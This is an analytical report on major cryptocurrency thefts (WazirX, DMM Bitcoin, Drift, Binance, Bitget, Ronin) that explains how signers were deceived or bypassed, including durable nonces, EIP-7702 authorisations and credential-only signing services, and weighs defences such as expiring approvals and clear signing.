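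The same analysis proposes choosing the signers at random for each transaction, so that attackers cannot just infect the computers of the usual three. This could also invalidate signatures the attackers have already collected, since a group with clean computers would complete its transaction and advance the nonce. But if staff respond to every failure by immediately drawing new signers and retrying, they may eventually give the attackers every signature they need.

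### DMM Bitcoin: an altered request

On 31 May 2024, seven weeks before the WazirX theft, DMM Bitcoin detected the loss of 4,502.9 bitcoin. In December, the FBI, the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center and Japan's National Police Agency blamed North Korean hackers for the theft. According to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto’s DMM* (2024), one of the hackers posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn in late March and contacted an employee of Ginco, a Japanese wallet software company. The hacker sent a malicious script disguised as a pre-employment test. The employee, who had access to Ginco's wallet management system, copied the code.

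The agencies said that in late May the attackers "likely" used their access to "manipulate a legitimate transaction request by a DMM employee", as The Record quotes them. Police found that the attackers had falsified both amounts and destinations, according to *North Korean hackers behind $307 million DMM Bitcoin heist, FBI says*. As in the other thefts, someone began a genuine transfer and a different one took place. But the agencies describe the manipulation only as likely, and they do not explain what DMM's staff saw when they approved the transfer or whether any screen displayed the true destination.

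### Missing records and unresolved blame

In September 2024, Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered DMM to identify the cause of the loss and clarify who was responsible, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's DMM Gets Biz Improvement Order over Bitcoin Loss*. DMM had decided to close by the time the police named the attackers in December. Trend Micro's *仮想通貨(暗号資産)取引所を狙う攻撃を考察* (2024) reports that the company was still seeking an explanation at that point of how the theft had worked and why nobody had prevented it.

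Two audits did not settle whether WazirX or Liminal was at fault. WazirX hired Mandiant, which reported on 14 August 2024 that it "did not identify evidence of compromise" on the three laptops used for signing. WazirX's chief executive, Nischal Shetty, took this as proof that the fault was not on WazirX's side. Fortune India also reported Liminal's reply that nobody had told it the audit's scope or methods, and that clean laptops would raise doubts about the rest of WazirX's network. Liminal then hired Grant Thornton, which found no evidence of compromise in Liminal's interface or the servers behind it, according to CryptoSlate's *Liminal cleared by independent security audit after WazirX breach, no vulnerabilities found*.

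Both auditors may have reported accurately, since an inspection weeks later may find nothing on a machine that was compromised on the day of the theft. Radiant's attackers removed traces of their malware about three minutes after the theft, and Bybit's attackers restored the clean web page even sooner. But each company had chosen and paid its own auditor, and neither published enough evidence for the public to check the auditor's conclusion. Liminal left its screenshots and audit logs out of the published account, citing security.

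The sequence that Liminal published does not settle the matter either, because both explanations predict almost all of it:

| Evidence | If WazirX's computers were infected | If Liminal's page was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction on the signer's screen | Genuine | Genuine |
| Payload sent to the hardware wallet | Hostile | Hostile |
| Signature returned to Liminal's server | Mismatched | Mismatched |
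| Page code that Liminal's server sent out | Clean | Altered |

They differ only in the last line. In the Bybit case, investigators could fill in that line from cached and archived copies of the altered script. Neither WazirX nor Liminal has published a comparable copy.

People have inferred the cause of the WazirX theft from its resemblance to other thefts, and have reached different conclusions. Liminal's *WazirX Incident Update* notes that Radiant's signers experienced the same mismatches and rejection errors, and that the cause there was malware on their devices. A few months later Bybit lost its money through an altered page. Cyfrin, as quoted by dshr, then wrote that Safe's interface was now believed to be the entry point at WazirX, Radiant and Bybit. That contradicts investigators' finding of malware at Radiant. It also fits WazirX poorly, since WazirX's signers worked through Liminal's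 interface. The independent analysis considers a malicious browser extension the most likely cause at WazirX, but this too is an inference from how such attacks usually work.

Uncertainty about individual thefts also affects the statistics that companies and regulators use to set priorities. *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a Deloitte Tohmatsu study for Japan's regulator, uses a database kept by the security firm SlowMist to group thefts since 2023 by method. It counts 17 thefts through compromised suppliers, worth $1.59 billion, of which Bybit accounts for $1.46 billion. The remaining $130 million is less than either WazirX or DMM lost, so the category can't include either theft, even though the police traced the DMM theft to a supplier's employee.

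Japan's Financial Services Agency responded to the DMM theft before the police had explained it. In *暗号資産の流出リスクへの対応等に関する注意喚起及び自主点検要請について* (2024), the agency asked exchanges to check that involving several people in a cold-wallet withdrawal works as a real control. It also asked whether their transaction logs and security-room recordings would let them find the cause of a theft quickly. A camera pointed at the signing desk has an advantage over a log because malware on the signer's computer can falsify the log but does not control the camera.

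*北朝鮮を背景とするサイバー攻撃グループ TraderTraitor によるサイバー攻撃について（注意喚起）* (2024), an alert from Japan's National Police Agency, NISC and Financial Services Agency about the group behind the DMM theft, recommends collecting logs centrally because intruders may erase those on an infected computer. For a dispute like the one between WazirX and Liminal, the useful record would include the page code each browser received, the transaction it displayed, the payload it passed to the hardware wallet and what that device showed. If only one company held the record, the other could question it, so both companies, or someone independent of them, would need to hold a copy from before the theft.

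## Drift, 2026: approvals signed in advance and used later

On 1 April 2026, thieves took most of the money held by Drift, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. Two of the five signers on its Security Council, which controlled the service's settings, had signed transactions that handed administrative control to the attackers. The attackers kept these signatures until they were ready to use them, whereas at Bybit, the attackers there drained the wallet less than three minutes after their code had swapped the transaction.

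Bloomberg Government's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reported Drift's first estimate of the loss, about $280 million. The security firm BlockSec traced $285 million to the attackers' wallet, and Drift later counted $295 million. According to Four Pillars, the service held roughly $309 million just before the theft.

### Signatures that expire and signatures that don't

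An ordinary Solana transaction contains a recent blockhash, the hash of a block the network has just added. Validators reject the transaction if that hash is no longer among the latest 151. Blocks arrive every 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, so a signed transaction expires after 60 to 90 seconds, according to *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) by the security firm OtterSec. Signatures for a Safe wallet on Ethereum have no such limit.

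Some signers need more than the 90 seconds for which a Solana transaction normally stays valid. Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces*, a design document for Solana's software, gives the example of custodians, which hold cryptocurrency for others. DFNS, which sells wallet software to businesses, describes customers who prepare a transaction online, carry it to an offline machine to sign, and send it hours later. Solana's guide for payment developers compares such a transaction to a signed cheque, which doesn't expire in 90 seconds either. The comparison suits a payment of a fixed sum better than a transfer of administrative control, which doesn't specify an amount.

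Durable nonces meet this need. Someone first creates a nonce account, a small record on the blockchain that stores a one-time value and names an authority, the key that may change the value. This costs about 0.0015 SOL, or 12 cents at November 2026 prices. The transaction then includes the stored value in place of a recent blockhash, and its first instruction replaces, or "advances", that value. The signature stays valid until the value changes.

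When someone submits the transaction, the network checks that the two values match, advances the stored one and runs the remaining instructions. Solana's *Durable Nonces* explains that the value advances even if those instructions fail, so nobody can submit the same transaction twice. According to tempxyz's *Durable Nonces*, the authority can also cancel a pending transaction at any time by advancing the value. Signers can do this only if they know the nonce account exists and hold its authority key.

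A Safe wallet numbers all its transactions in one sequence, so a single successful transfer at WazirX would have made the stolen signatures useless. A Solana signer can have many nonce accounts, each with its own value. Ordinary transactions do not change these values, so they do not invalidate old approvals.

### Three weeks of preparation

BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) and Four Pillars reconstructed the theft from blockchain records and Drift's own timeline.

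| Date or time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The attackers obtain funds to create a token called CVT, which they then trade back and forth at about $1 |
| 23 March | Four nonce accounts appear, two linked to council members and two controlled by the attackers |
| 27 March | Drift moves to a new multisig because the council's membership has changed |
| By 30 March | A nonce account linked to a member of the new council appears |
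| 1 April, about 16:04 | Drift makes a routine test withdrawal from its insurance fund |
| 1 April, about 16:05 | The attackers submit two signed transactions and gain administrative control |
| 1 April, soon afterwards | The attackers make 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes |
| 1 April, about 18:10 | Drift asks users to stop making deposits |

The blockchain shows when a transaction ran but not when anyone signed it. BlockSec takes the nonce accounts of 23 March as a sign that two members had already signed something. The accounts alone do not prove this, because a nonce account has to exist before anyone can sign with its value. They do set an earliest date for any signature that uses their values, because the network derives each value from a recent blockhash, which nobody can predict.

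According to BlockSec, the move to a new multisig on 27 March invalidated any signatures collected under the old one. The approvals used in the theft were therefore probably no more than five days old. *Drift Protocol*, an incident report by the cryptocurrency cover provider Nexus Mutual, says the attackers had the transactions signed months in advance, which does not fit this sequence. The attackers spent their months of preparation winning the trust of Drift's staff.

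Drift had thus revoked the attackers' approvals without knowing that they might exist. The protection lasted about three days. BlockSec suggests that reorganising the council may even have helped the attackers, because members expect unusual administrative requests at such times. Nexus Mutual also dates the removal of Drift's timelock, an enforced delay before an approved change takes effect, to 27 March. If that date is right, the new signatures were more useful to the attackers than the old ones, which would still have left Drift some time to react.

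### Two approvals, two seconds apart

Drift's council used Squads, a multisig on Solana in which members record their approvals on the blockchain. Normally the other members can see a proposal while it waits for a second approval. The attackers' first transaction created the proposal and recorded one member's approval. The second recorded the other member's approval and executed the proposal. They submitted the second transaction four block intervals after the first, so the remaining members had about two seconds to notice.

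If the signatures had expired normally, the attackers would have had to either submit the first within 90 seconds, which would have left the proposal in public view until they obtained the second, or deceive both members at almost the same time. If each member had signed at a random moment in the five days before the theft, the two signatures would have fallen within 90 seconds of each other about once in 2,400 cases. Attackers could greatly improve those odds by timing their requests, but that would take planning.

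The low threshold also helped the attackers. If each signer has a one-in-five chance of being deceived, as in the illustration of Radiant's case, attackers deceive at least two of five signers 26% of the time, compared with 6% for at least three. Attackers who have spent months getting to know a team may have far better odds.

The proposal changed the administrator address in Drift's program. Four Pillars found that the attackers then removed the main safeguards in one transaction. They listed CVT as collateral, an asset that users can borrow against, and took its price from a feed they controlled. They also gave it the greatest possible weight as collateral and raised the withdrawal limits on Drift's main markets. The pool where people could trade CVT had started with about $500. The attackers deposited their CVT and withdrew other people's money against it.

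None of these steps needed another signature from the council. The two approvals had created standing authority over every setting the administrator could change, and Drift's contracts worked as designed. Drift halted the service at 18:31, almost two and a half hours after the takeover, according to its recovery plan.

### What the signers saw

In its first statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Drift described "a novel attack involving durable nonces". It had found no flaw in its contracts and no evidence that anyone had stolen seed phrases, the lists of words used to recreate a wallet's keys. It suspected social engineering or "transaction misrepresentation". Four Pillars takes "transaction misrepresentation" to mean that the members thought they were signing routine transactions.

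A fuller account followed on 5 April. BeInCrypto's *Drift Protocol’s $285 Million Heist Started With a Handshake* reports that the attackers had posed as a trading firm for six months. One Drift contributor had copied a software project that the supposed firm shared, and another had installed its test version of a wallet app. Drift considered both likely routes for malware. The attackers deleted their chats and malicious software after the theft. SEALS 911, a group that responds to cryptocurrency thefts, judged with medium-high confidence that the same people had robbed Radiant Capital.

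Drift said all the signers used cold wallets. Cyfrin's *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security* says they still could not verify what they were signing. Malware may have sent their devices a different payload from the one shown on their computers, as at Radiant. Or they may have seen the real request and misunderstood it, or trusted the person who asked them to sign. The signatures on the blockchain would look the same in each case.

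Later statements have not settled the question. On 3 June, Drift (2026) announced that Mandiant had "conclusively attributed" the attack to UNC6862, a North Korean group. Neither the announcement nor the recovery plan describes what the members' computers or signing devices displayed. Drift's new rules require dedicated signing devices and a check of each transaction outside the main signing interface. These rules would be sensible whichever explanation is right, though they might suggest that Drift suspects the computers.

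### An approval that outlives its reasons

Drift's approvals show a weakness that can exist even when every description is true. An approver judges an action under the conditions at signing, but it takes effect under the conditions at execution. Let *E*(*P*, *s*) be the effect of payload *P* when the world is in state *s*. Someone who signs at time 0 judges *E*(*P*, *s*<sub>0</sub>), but the network produces *E*(*P*, *s*<sub>t</sub>) when it executes the payload at a later time *t*.

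If the approval lasts for a period *T* and an attacker decides when to submit it, the worst possible loss is

max *L*(*P*, *s*<sub>t</sub>), for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T*,

where *L* is the loss from running the payload at time *t*. Extending *T* can raise this maximum but never lower it. With a durable nonce, *T* has no upper limit unless someone advances the value.

Suppose a member of a council like Drift's signs a transaction raising the withdrawal limit for an hour of maintenance. The screen shows the correct market and limit, and the member understands both. The staff then cancel the maintenance, but anyone who holds the signed transaction can still use it to raise the limit a month later. The screen's description is accurate but doesn't show that the approval has no end date. A second screen that decoded the same fields would omit this too.

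A wallet that decodes a durable-nonce transaction could add the missing warning that the signature will not expire. The network recognises these transactions by their first instruction, which the wallet can also read. Signers would then have to know whether the task needs such a signature, which it rarely does when all the council's members are online.

Handing control of Drift to a stranger would have been a mistake on any date, so the loss can't be blamed only on an outdated approval. A member who understood the payload would have refused to sign it. The delay also helped the attackers by letting them collect the signatures separately, keep the proposal hidden and attack once their worthless token was ready.

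The security firm Cyvers, quoted by DL News, said that the theft "closely mirrors the Bybit hack" because signers in both cases unknowingly approved malicious transactions. The comparison is fair for the signing, but the two cases call for different defences. A one-hour limit on signatures would have made no difference at Bybit, but it would have forced Drift's attackers to obtain both signatures and finish their preparations within the hour.

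### Expiry and revocation

OtterSec had described this danger on 22 February 2025, the day after the Bybit theft and 13 months before Drift's. It warned that an attacker could collect durable-nonce signatures and use them at an indefinite time in the future. It also proposed a procedure for signers who cannot read what their devices show:

1. Confirm that no signer has a nonce account.
2. Have one signer sign and submit a transaction.
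3. Wait two minutes, so that any other signature taken at the same time expires.
4. Look on the blockchain for unexpected transactions from that signer, and only then move on to the next one.

For two signers, this means waiting about four minutes. The signers watch the payload's effects instead of reading it in advance, which works as long as they have an accurate view of the blockchain. The procedure also depends on the first step, because waiting doesn't protect against a signature that never expires. OtterSec's search finds nonce accounts that name the signer's key as their authority. But attackers could name their own key instead and add their own signature to the transaction. The search would then miss the account, and the signer couldn't cancel the transaction.

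Drift has since hired OtterSec to help redesign and audit its code. It has also disabled durable nonces for its signers and will enforce timelocks on critical changes. BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or can be revoked, which would suit custodians better than a ban on durable nonces. Signatures on Solana currently either expire after about a minute or have no time limit, but a company that takes an afternoon to approve a transaction needs signatures that stay valid for that long.

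Solana's developers are now considering whether to remove durable nonces for everyone. A draft proposal, SIMD-0723, published on 5 November 2026, would require every transaction to carry a recent blockhash. The change would take effect no earlier than 5 May 2027 (EconoTimes, *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027*, 2026). Any durable-nonce signature someone still held would then be useless.

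*Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that removing durable nonces would also have to wait for a replacement. The candidates would move control over long-lived approvals into programs on the blockchain, making each application responsible for letting its users revoke them. Fireblocks, a large custody company, objects to replacements built on contracts and wants a new transaction format instead, according to Basis Desk's *Solana Considers Removing Durable Nonces in SIMD-0723* (2026). Under either design, signers can revoke an approval only if they know they have given it, and Drift's signers apparently did not know they had.

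## Binance, Bitget and bridges: signing without a human approver

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, by sending requests to an internal service that signs for its hot wallets. The service signed the requests, which apparently carried no false description. The thieves deceived no one into signing, whereas Bybit's executives had approved a harmful payload because their browsers showed them a harmless one.

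Exchanges leave this kind of signing to software because customers expect quick withdrawals. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep some of their money in wallets that can pay out without a human in the loop. Binance 14, the Ethereum wallet that lost the most, had sent 18.9 million transactions. Checking each one for a minute would have taken a person 36 years without a break. The approver for such a wallet has to be a program, and its approval is only as reliable as the checks it makes.

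### Fake interviews and stolen credentials

The attack began in June, according to the report Binance (2026) published on 3 November. An engineer on the wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

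In September, someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer through a job-hunting site. After several interviews, including one with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. The DMM theft had begun with much the same trick two and a half years earlier. Binance's security software did not detect the malware, and the attackers removed traces of the break-in, as Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*.

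On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the signing service, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The FBI and other US agencies blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group also accused of robbing Bybit and DMM. Kim Yo Jong, a senior North Korean official, called the accusation "absurd" and said her government opposes all malicious acts in cyberspace, Greig reports.

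The table combines the times given by Binance and Donnelly.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October, 20:05 to 20:09 | Five hot wallets send 233.46 million XRP to the attackers |
| Soon afterwards | Other wallets send about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP; an internal alert warns of large transfers; 18,270 bitcoin leave |
| 20:20 | The attackers' program gains control of Binance 14 |
| 20:24 | One transaction takes about $2.53 billion out of Binance 14 |
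| 21:29 | Binance posts that user funds are safe |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ETH, becomes final |
| 30 October, 00:10 | Binance ends the program's control |

By Greig's account, almost $400 million had left before the alert. The remaining $5.9 billion or so, about 94% of the loss, therefore left after Binance had a warning. Most of the money was gone within about twenty minutes, leaving staff very little time to work out what was happening and shut down the right system.

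### A service that checked the sender

In a normal withdrawal, a customer requests a payment and the exchange's software builds a payload to carry it out. Azuma (2026), in *币安60亿美元惊天窃案流程全复盘*, writes that at large exchanges the software must usually pass the request through a policy engine, which applies risk rules, before the signing machines produce a signature. Binance says the attackers used the signing service "to initiate transactions outside the normal withdrawal process".

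Binance is keeping some technical details confidential, so outsiders have to infer what the service checked from what it signed. It signed enormous transfers that no customer had requested, and the attackers had valid credentials. The simplest explanation is that the service accepted a request because of who appeared to have sent it. If *c* is the sender's credential and *V*(*c*) equals 1 when the credential is valid, the service signs a payload *P* whenever

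*V*(*c*) = 1.

*P* does not appear in this condition. A service that also checked the request would sign only if

*V*(*c*) = 1 and *P* carries out an unpaid instruction in *R*,

where *R* is a record of what customers have asked for. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, who propose a withdrawal protocol in response to the theft, identify this connection between the customer's instruction and the signed transaction as the missing property.

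The service may have applied some rules of its own. Binance is reviewing its "signing policy coverage", which suggests that rules existed but did not cover these requests. Either way, the attackers used a stolen credential to get a signature on whatever they wrote.

Binance had also divided the wallet's key using multi-party computation (MPC), in which several machines each hold a share of the key and produce signatures together. The whole key never exists in one place, so a thief who breaks into one machine can't sign with the share stored there. But if all the machines act on requests from the same service, an attacker who controls that service can get them all to sign. Bybit's three signers had the same weakness because they all relied on one web page.

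### Did the keys leak?

Early accounts disagreed on whether the attackers had stolen a key. On 30 October, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported "no evidence of any wallet private key leak". The security firm Blockaid had assumed that the attackers signed with a leaked copy of the wallet's private key, according to its analysis, published in Chinese in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026). The difference matters because a thief with a leaked key can sign outside the signing service, so adding checks to that service would not secure the wallet.

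Azuma argues from the blockchain records that the attackers controlled the signing system but did not have the keys. One of his arguments is that they submitted fifty signed authorisations with consecutive nonces, which looks like guesswork, and that a thief with the key could have controlled the transaction precisely. This is weak evidence, because Binance was still paying customers from the same wallet, so the nonce kept changing and a thief with the key would have had to guess too.

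His other argument is better. Money left wallets on Ethereum, Bitcoin and Tron within minutes, and those chains do not all use the same signing methods. A key thief would have needed a separate key for each wallet, while a single break-in at the service that directed the signing would explain every transfer. Binance's later statement that the wallet used MPC also supports him, because there was no complete key to copy. But an exchange has good reason to prefer this explanation, since it means its keys are still safe. Binance has said that independent firms will review its findings.

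### One signature, continuing control

An ordinary Ethereum account has a private key but no program. In May 2025, an upgrade called EIP-7702 let these accounts run a contract's code. Whoever holds the key signs an authorisation that names the contract. Once the network accepts it, the account can run that contract's code, which can spend the account's money. The feature has ordinary uses, such as bundling ten payments into one transaction.

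The payload that Bybit's executives signed replaced the program controlling a Safe wallet, whereas the authorisation at Binance attached a program to an account that previously had none. The attackers had written this program to accept commands only from them, so they would no longer need the signing service once it had signed the authorisation. They had it sign fifty versions so that one would carry the right nonce. A check of the contents of any version should have shown that it was unusual, but a signer that checked only the credential would have treated all fifty as valid requests.

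Donnelly explains that the attackers used the program because Binance 14 held 64 different assets. Emptying it through ordinary payments would have required 64 signatures, each of which might have attracted attention. With the program, the attackers took about 167,000 ETH and 63 other tokens in one transaction.

The authorisation gave the attackers standing authority, as the change of administrator had at Drift. Someone who wrongly approves a single payment of amount *q* loses at most *q*. Someone who wrongly gives a program control of a wallet can lose

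*B* + *I*<sub>t</sub> + *C*,

where *B* is the wallet's balance, *I*<sub>t</sub> is the money that arrives before the owner ends the program's control at time *t*, and *C* is the money in other accounts that obey the wallet.

All three terms mattered at Binance. The attackers took about $2.53 billion from the balance. According to Donnelly, Binance's own operations then kept sending money to the wallet. A second account could be controlled only through Binance 14, so the attackers were also able to take 780 million USDC (a token worth about one dollar) from it, and then another 43 million. Even without the money that arrived later, this one authorisation cost Binance about $3.35 billion, more than half the total loss.

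Donnelly writes that the second account "worked exactly as designed". It shared the signing service's flaw of checking who sent an order but not whether the order made sense. A rule that only Binance 14 may move the money protects the money only while Binance controls Binance 14.

### Why stopping withdrawals did not stop the theft

Binance suspended withdrawals, but this only stopped payments that went through its own systems. The attackers' program was on the blockchain and no longer needed Binance's signature, so shutting down the hot-wallet service or cancelling the stolen credentials could not end its control of the wallet. Only a new authorisation signed with the wallet's key could do that. Binance submitted one at 00:10, three hours and 50 minutes after the program had taken control. The new authorisation named the zero address, which has no code, so the account no longer had a program.

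Binance partly blames MPC for the delay. There was no single private key that staff could use to cancel the authorisation immediately, so they had to develop a special procedure during the theft. This explanation seems incomplete, because the same MPC system had signed fifty authorisations for the attackers. The staff may have shut down the service they needed, stopped trusting it, or never prepared a request of this type. A company that allows its signers to grant standing authority could write and rehearse the cancellation in advance, and keep a way to sign it that doesn't depend on the system under attack.

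Part of the money was recoverable because some tokens have issuers that can freeze them. Binance reported on 3 November that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. Donnelly estimated that the attackers still held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze.

### Bitget: a forged instruction

Five weeks before the Binance theft, attackers took about $387 million from the exchange Bitget. Donnelly writes that Bitget lost its money "the same way". The two thefts look alike from outside, since the exchanges' own systems signed the transfers and neither company found that its keys had leaked. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million* that Bitget said the attackers had tricked its internal approval system.

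Gracy Chen, Bitget's chief executive, said that the attackers had compromised a backend system, "used it to spoof transaction data, and triggered our authorization process", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole $351.6M After Backend Compromise* (2026). FintecDaily's *Bitget遭3.88亿美元黑客攻击* (2026) summarises a fuller account given in a livestream about 36 hours after the attack. According to that account, the attackers exploited an unknown flaw in another company's security product to obtain valid credentials. They logged in normally, wrote forged withdrawal commands into the wallet's backend and deleted each command after the transfer.

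| | Binance | Bitget |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Employees' computers | A flaw in another company's security product |
| What the attackers gave the signing system | Requests from outside the withdrawal process | Forged withdrawal commands |
| Evidence of leaked keys | None found | None, according to the company |
| Control that outlasted access to the signing system | Yes, through EIP-7702 | None reported |
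| What ended the theft | A new authorisation on the blockchain | Shutting down the signing service |

The Bitget theft resembles the Bybit theft more than the Binance theft does. Bitget's signing system was given a false description, a record of a withdrawal that no customer had requested, and approved a payload that matched it. In terms of the condition above, comparing *P* with *R* would not have helped if the attackers could write to *R*. The accounts leave some doubt about how much the system compared. Chen described false data going through the authorisation process, while FintecDaily reports that the forged commands bypassed the risk checks. Both would be true if the attackers inserted their commands after the risk checks but before authorisation.

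The attackers began at 18:31 UTC on 24 September with two transfers, of 0.84 ETH and 93 TRX, too small to trigger an alarm. The large transfers started at 18:58. Seven minutes later, a reconciliation system, which compares the company's records with one another, found a large discrepancy, and Bitget's software automatically blocked every withdrawal request.

The transfers continued for more than two hours. The block stopped customers from submitting requests, but the attackers were presumably inserting theirs at a later stage. They made 17 large transfers totaling about $360 million by 20:09, and another seven worth about $28 million between 20:55 and 21:23. Bitget stopped the signing service at 21:44.

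Bitget may have delayed partly because it did not yet know whether its keys had leaked. At 20:40 its wallet team began moving the remaining money to cold wallets in case they had. This was a sensible response to leaked keys, but moving money needs signatures, so the team may have had to keep running the same service the attackers were using. FintecDaily does not say why the service stayed on, but a company with a separate way to sign emergency transfers could turn the service off and still move its money.

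The reconciliation system detected the fraud even though the attackers were deleting their forged commands, so it must have used at least one record they had not falsified. Bitget ran the reconciliation after payment, when it could only raise an alarm. Running it before signing each large transfer could have stopped the first one, but customers would have had to wait for it to finish.

### Bridges and their validators

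Bridges also depend on automated approval. A blockchain keeps track only of its own coins, so nobody can send ether directly to a blockchain that has no ether. A bridge gets round this by locking coins on one blockchain and issuing matching tokens on another. Suppose someone wants to move 100 coins from blockchain A to blockchain B and later bring them back:

1. The holder sends the coins to the bridge's contract on A, which locks them.
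2. The bridge's validators see the deposit and approve the creation of 100 matching tokens on B.
3. When the holder wants the coins back, the holder destroys the tokens on B.
4. The validators confirm this and sign an approval, and the contract on A releases the coins.

These validators are computers run for the bridge, and they may be separate from the ones that maintain the two ledgers. In this design, the contract on A cannot read B's ledger, so it treats enough validator signatures as proof that someone destroyed the tokens on B. Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, requires signatures from 100 of its 150 validators, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Assume it's cooked*. If enough validators sign a withdrawal when no one has destroyed matching tokens on B, the contract pays out other people's coins.

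In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million in ether and USDC from the bridge of Ronin, a blockchain Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Five of the bridge's nine validators had to approve each withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of them, and the attackers broke into the company's systems and stole the keys to those four.

The attackers got the fifth signature through a permission that should have been revoked. In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users, for help with heavy traffic. The DAO, which ran its own validator, allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attackers used it three months later.

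The attackers had the keys to four of Ronin's validators and could sign whatever they liked with them. They didn't need to show anyone a false description, so better displays or more careful approvers would have made no difference. The useful comparison with Binance is the fifth signature. It came from a permission that the Axie DAO had given knowingly and for a good reason, but that stayed in force after it was no longer needed. An end date on the permission would have prevented the problem, but an accurate description at the time of approval would not have.

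Because Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, the attackers needed to compromise only two organisations to reach the threshold of five, and the forgotten permission reduced that to one. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ETH. It then raised the threshold to eight of nine.

### Checking the request

A program that approves transactions can decode every field, compare an address of 40 hexadecimal characters exactly, and do the same for the next million payments without getting tired or trusting a familiar logo. It therefore avoids many of the human weaknesses in the earlier thefts. But it still needs to check what each action does. If it checks only a credential, a thief who steals that credential has the program's full authority, and there is no human reader who might notice that the requests are odd.

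The attackers' requests at Binance would have been easy to tell from customer withdrawals. The transfers matched no customer's instruction, and the EIP-7702 authorisation was a request to give an outside program control of Binance's wallet, which no customer payment requires. If Binance used such authorisations itself, for instance to bundle payments, its software could have rejected the attackers' program by comparing a single field with a short list of Binance's own contracts.

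Bitget shows that a program can match a payload perfectly against a record and still approve a theft if attackers wrote the record. The service that requests signatures therefore must not be able to create or edit the instructions that justify them, and the signer must get those instructions through a channel that service doesn't control. Bridge validators face the same problem with data from another blockchain. Even a hundred validators with safe keys and correct software would approve a false withdrawal if they all got that data from the same corrupted server.

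## Making transaction descriptions readable and true

A program can decode every byte of a payload, but a person approving it needs a translation. Wallet developers have tried four ways to provide or check that translation, each of which depends on something an attacker might control.

| Defence | Who or what produces the description | What the signer must trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
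| Structured messages (EIP-712) | The signing device, from named fields in the message | The device | A field can contain an operation that the device has not decoded |
| Clear signing (ERC-7730) | The signing device, using a file that the contract's developers usually write | The device, the file, its reviewers, and outside data such as token names | The file can be missing, wrong or out of date |
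| Simulation | A program that runs the payload on a copy of the blockchain | The program, its copy of the blockchain, and the computer that supplies the payload | The blockchain can change before the real transaction runs |
| Recomputing the hash | A second computer, from details the signer gives it | That computer, its software, and the source of the details | A matching hash does not explain what the payload does |

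### Why labelled fields were not enough

EIP-712 labels a message's fields but leaves an instruction nested in the data field as hexadecimal. That instruction can contain a batch of others, so even routine transactions become very long. *ERC-8213*, a proposal from the security company Cyfrin, gives the example of a Safe owner who lets the lending service Aave take a token and deposits the token in the same transaction. A GridPlus device needed three pages to show the data and a Trezor needed eight. A Ledger stopped before the end, but it also showed two hashes that the owner could check. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, posted on the Ethereum Research forum after the Bybit theft, includes a picture of a hardware wallet asking its user to verify the 54th field of a Safe transaction, with more fields to follow. The post argues that nobody will realistically check them all, so the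 effect is the same as blind signing.

A wallet could go further and decode the nested instruction with the contract's ABI, a list of its functions and the types of their inputs. This would make the payload easier to read, but *Blind Signing* (Collins, 2026) gives two reasons why the resulting description may still be false. A function's name can mislead, as "transfer" did at Bybit. The ABI also identifies an input as a number without giving its unit, so 1000000 could be one USDC, a time or a fee.

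Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler contract instead. Bybit's cold wallet mostly made plain payments, so a contract that could only send ether and tokens would have been enough. It would not need delegatecall to outside code, and EIP-712 could let signers read its few fields in full. The company would have to pay to write and audit its own contract, but that cost is modest for a wallet that holds more than a billion dollars.

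### Clear signing and ERC-7730

For contracts that have to do more, clear signing supplies the missing information in a separate file called a descriptor. Ethereum's *ERC-7730* defines the format and leaves the writing mainly to the application's developers, who know what their functions are for. The first part of a descriptor lists the contract addresses and blockchains it applies to, the second gives names and constants, and the third specifies how the wallet should display each function.

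When a payload arrives, the wallet looks for a descriptor that matches the contract's address and blockchain. It uses the first four bytes of the data to find the function, decodes the inputs, and formats them according to the descriptor. In an example from Trail of Bits, a list of raw numbers becomes an offer to swap 0.5 ETH for at least 800 USDC, valid until a stated date. The hardware wallet formats the text, so malware on the computer can't change it without changing the payload, provided the descriptor is genuine.

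Developers can add a descriptor to an existing contract without redeploying it, as *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730* explains. Ledger's earlier method required a dedicated app on the device for each service. Trail of Bits counted fewer than 200 of these apps in June 2025, and many were for simple wallets.

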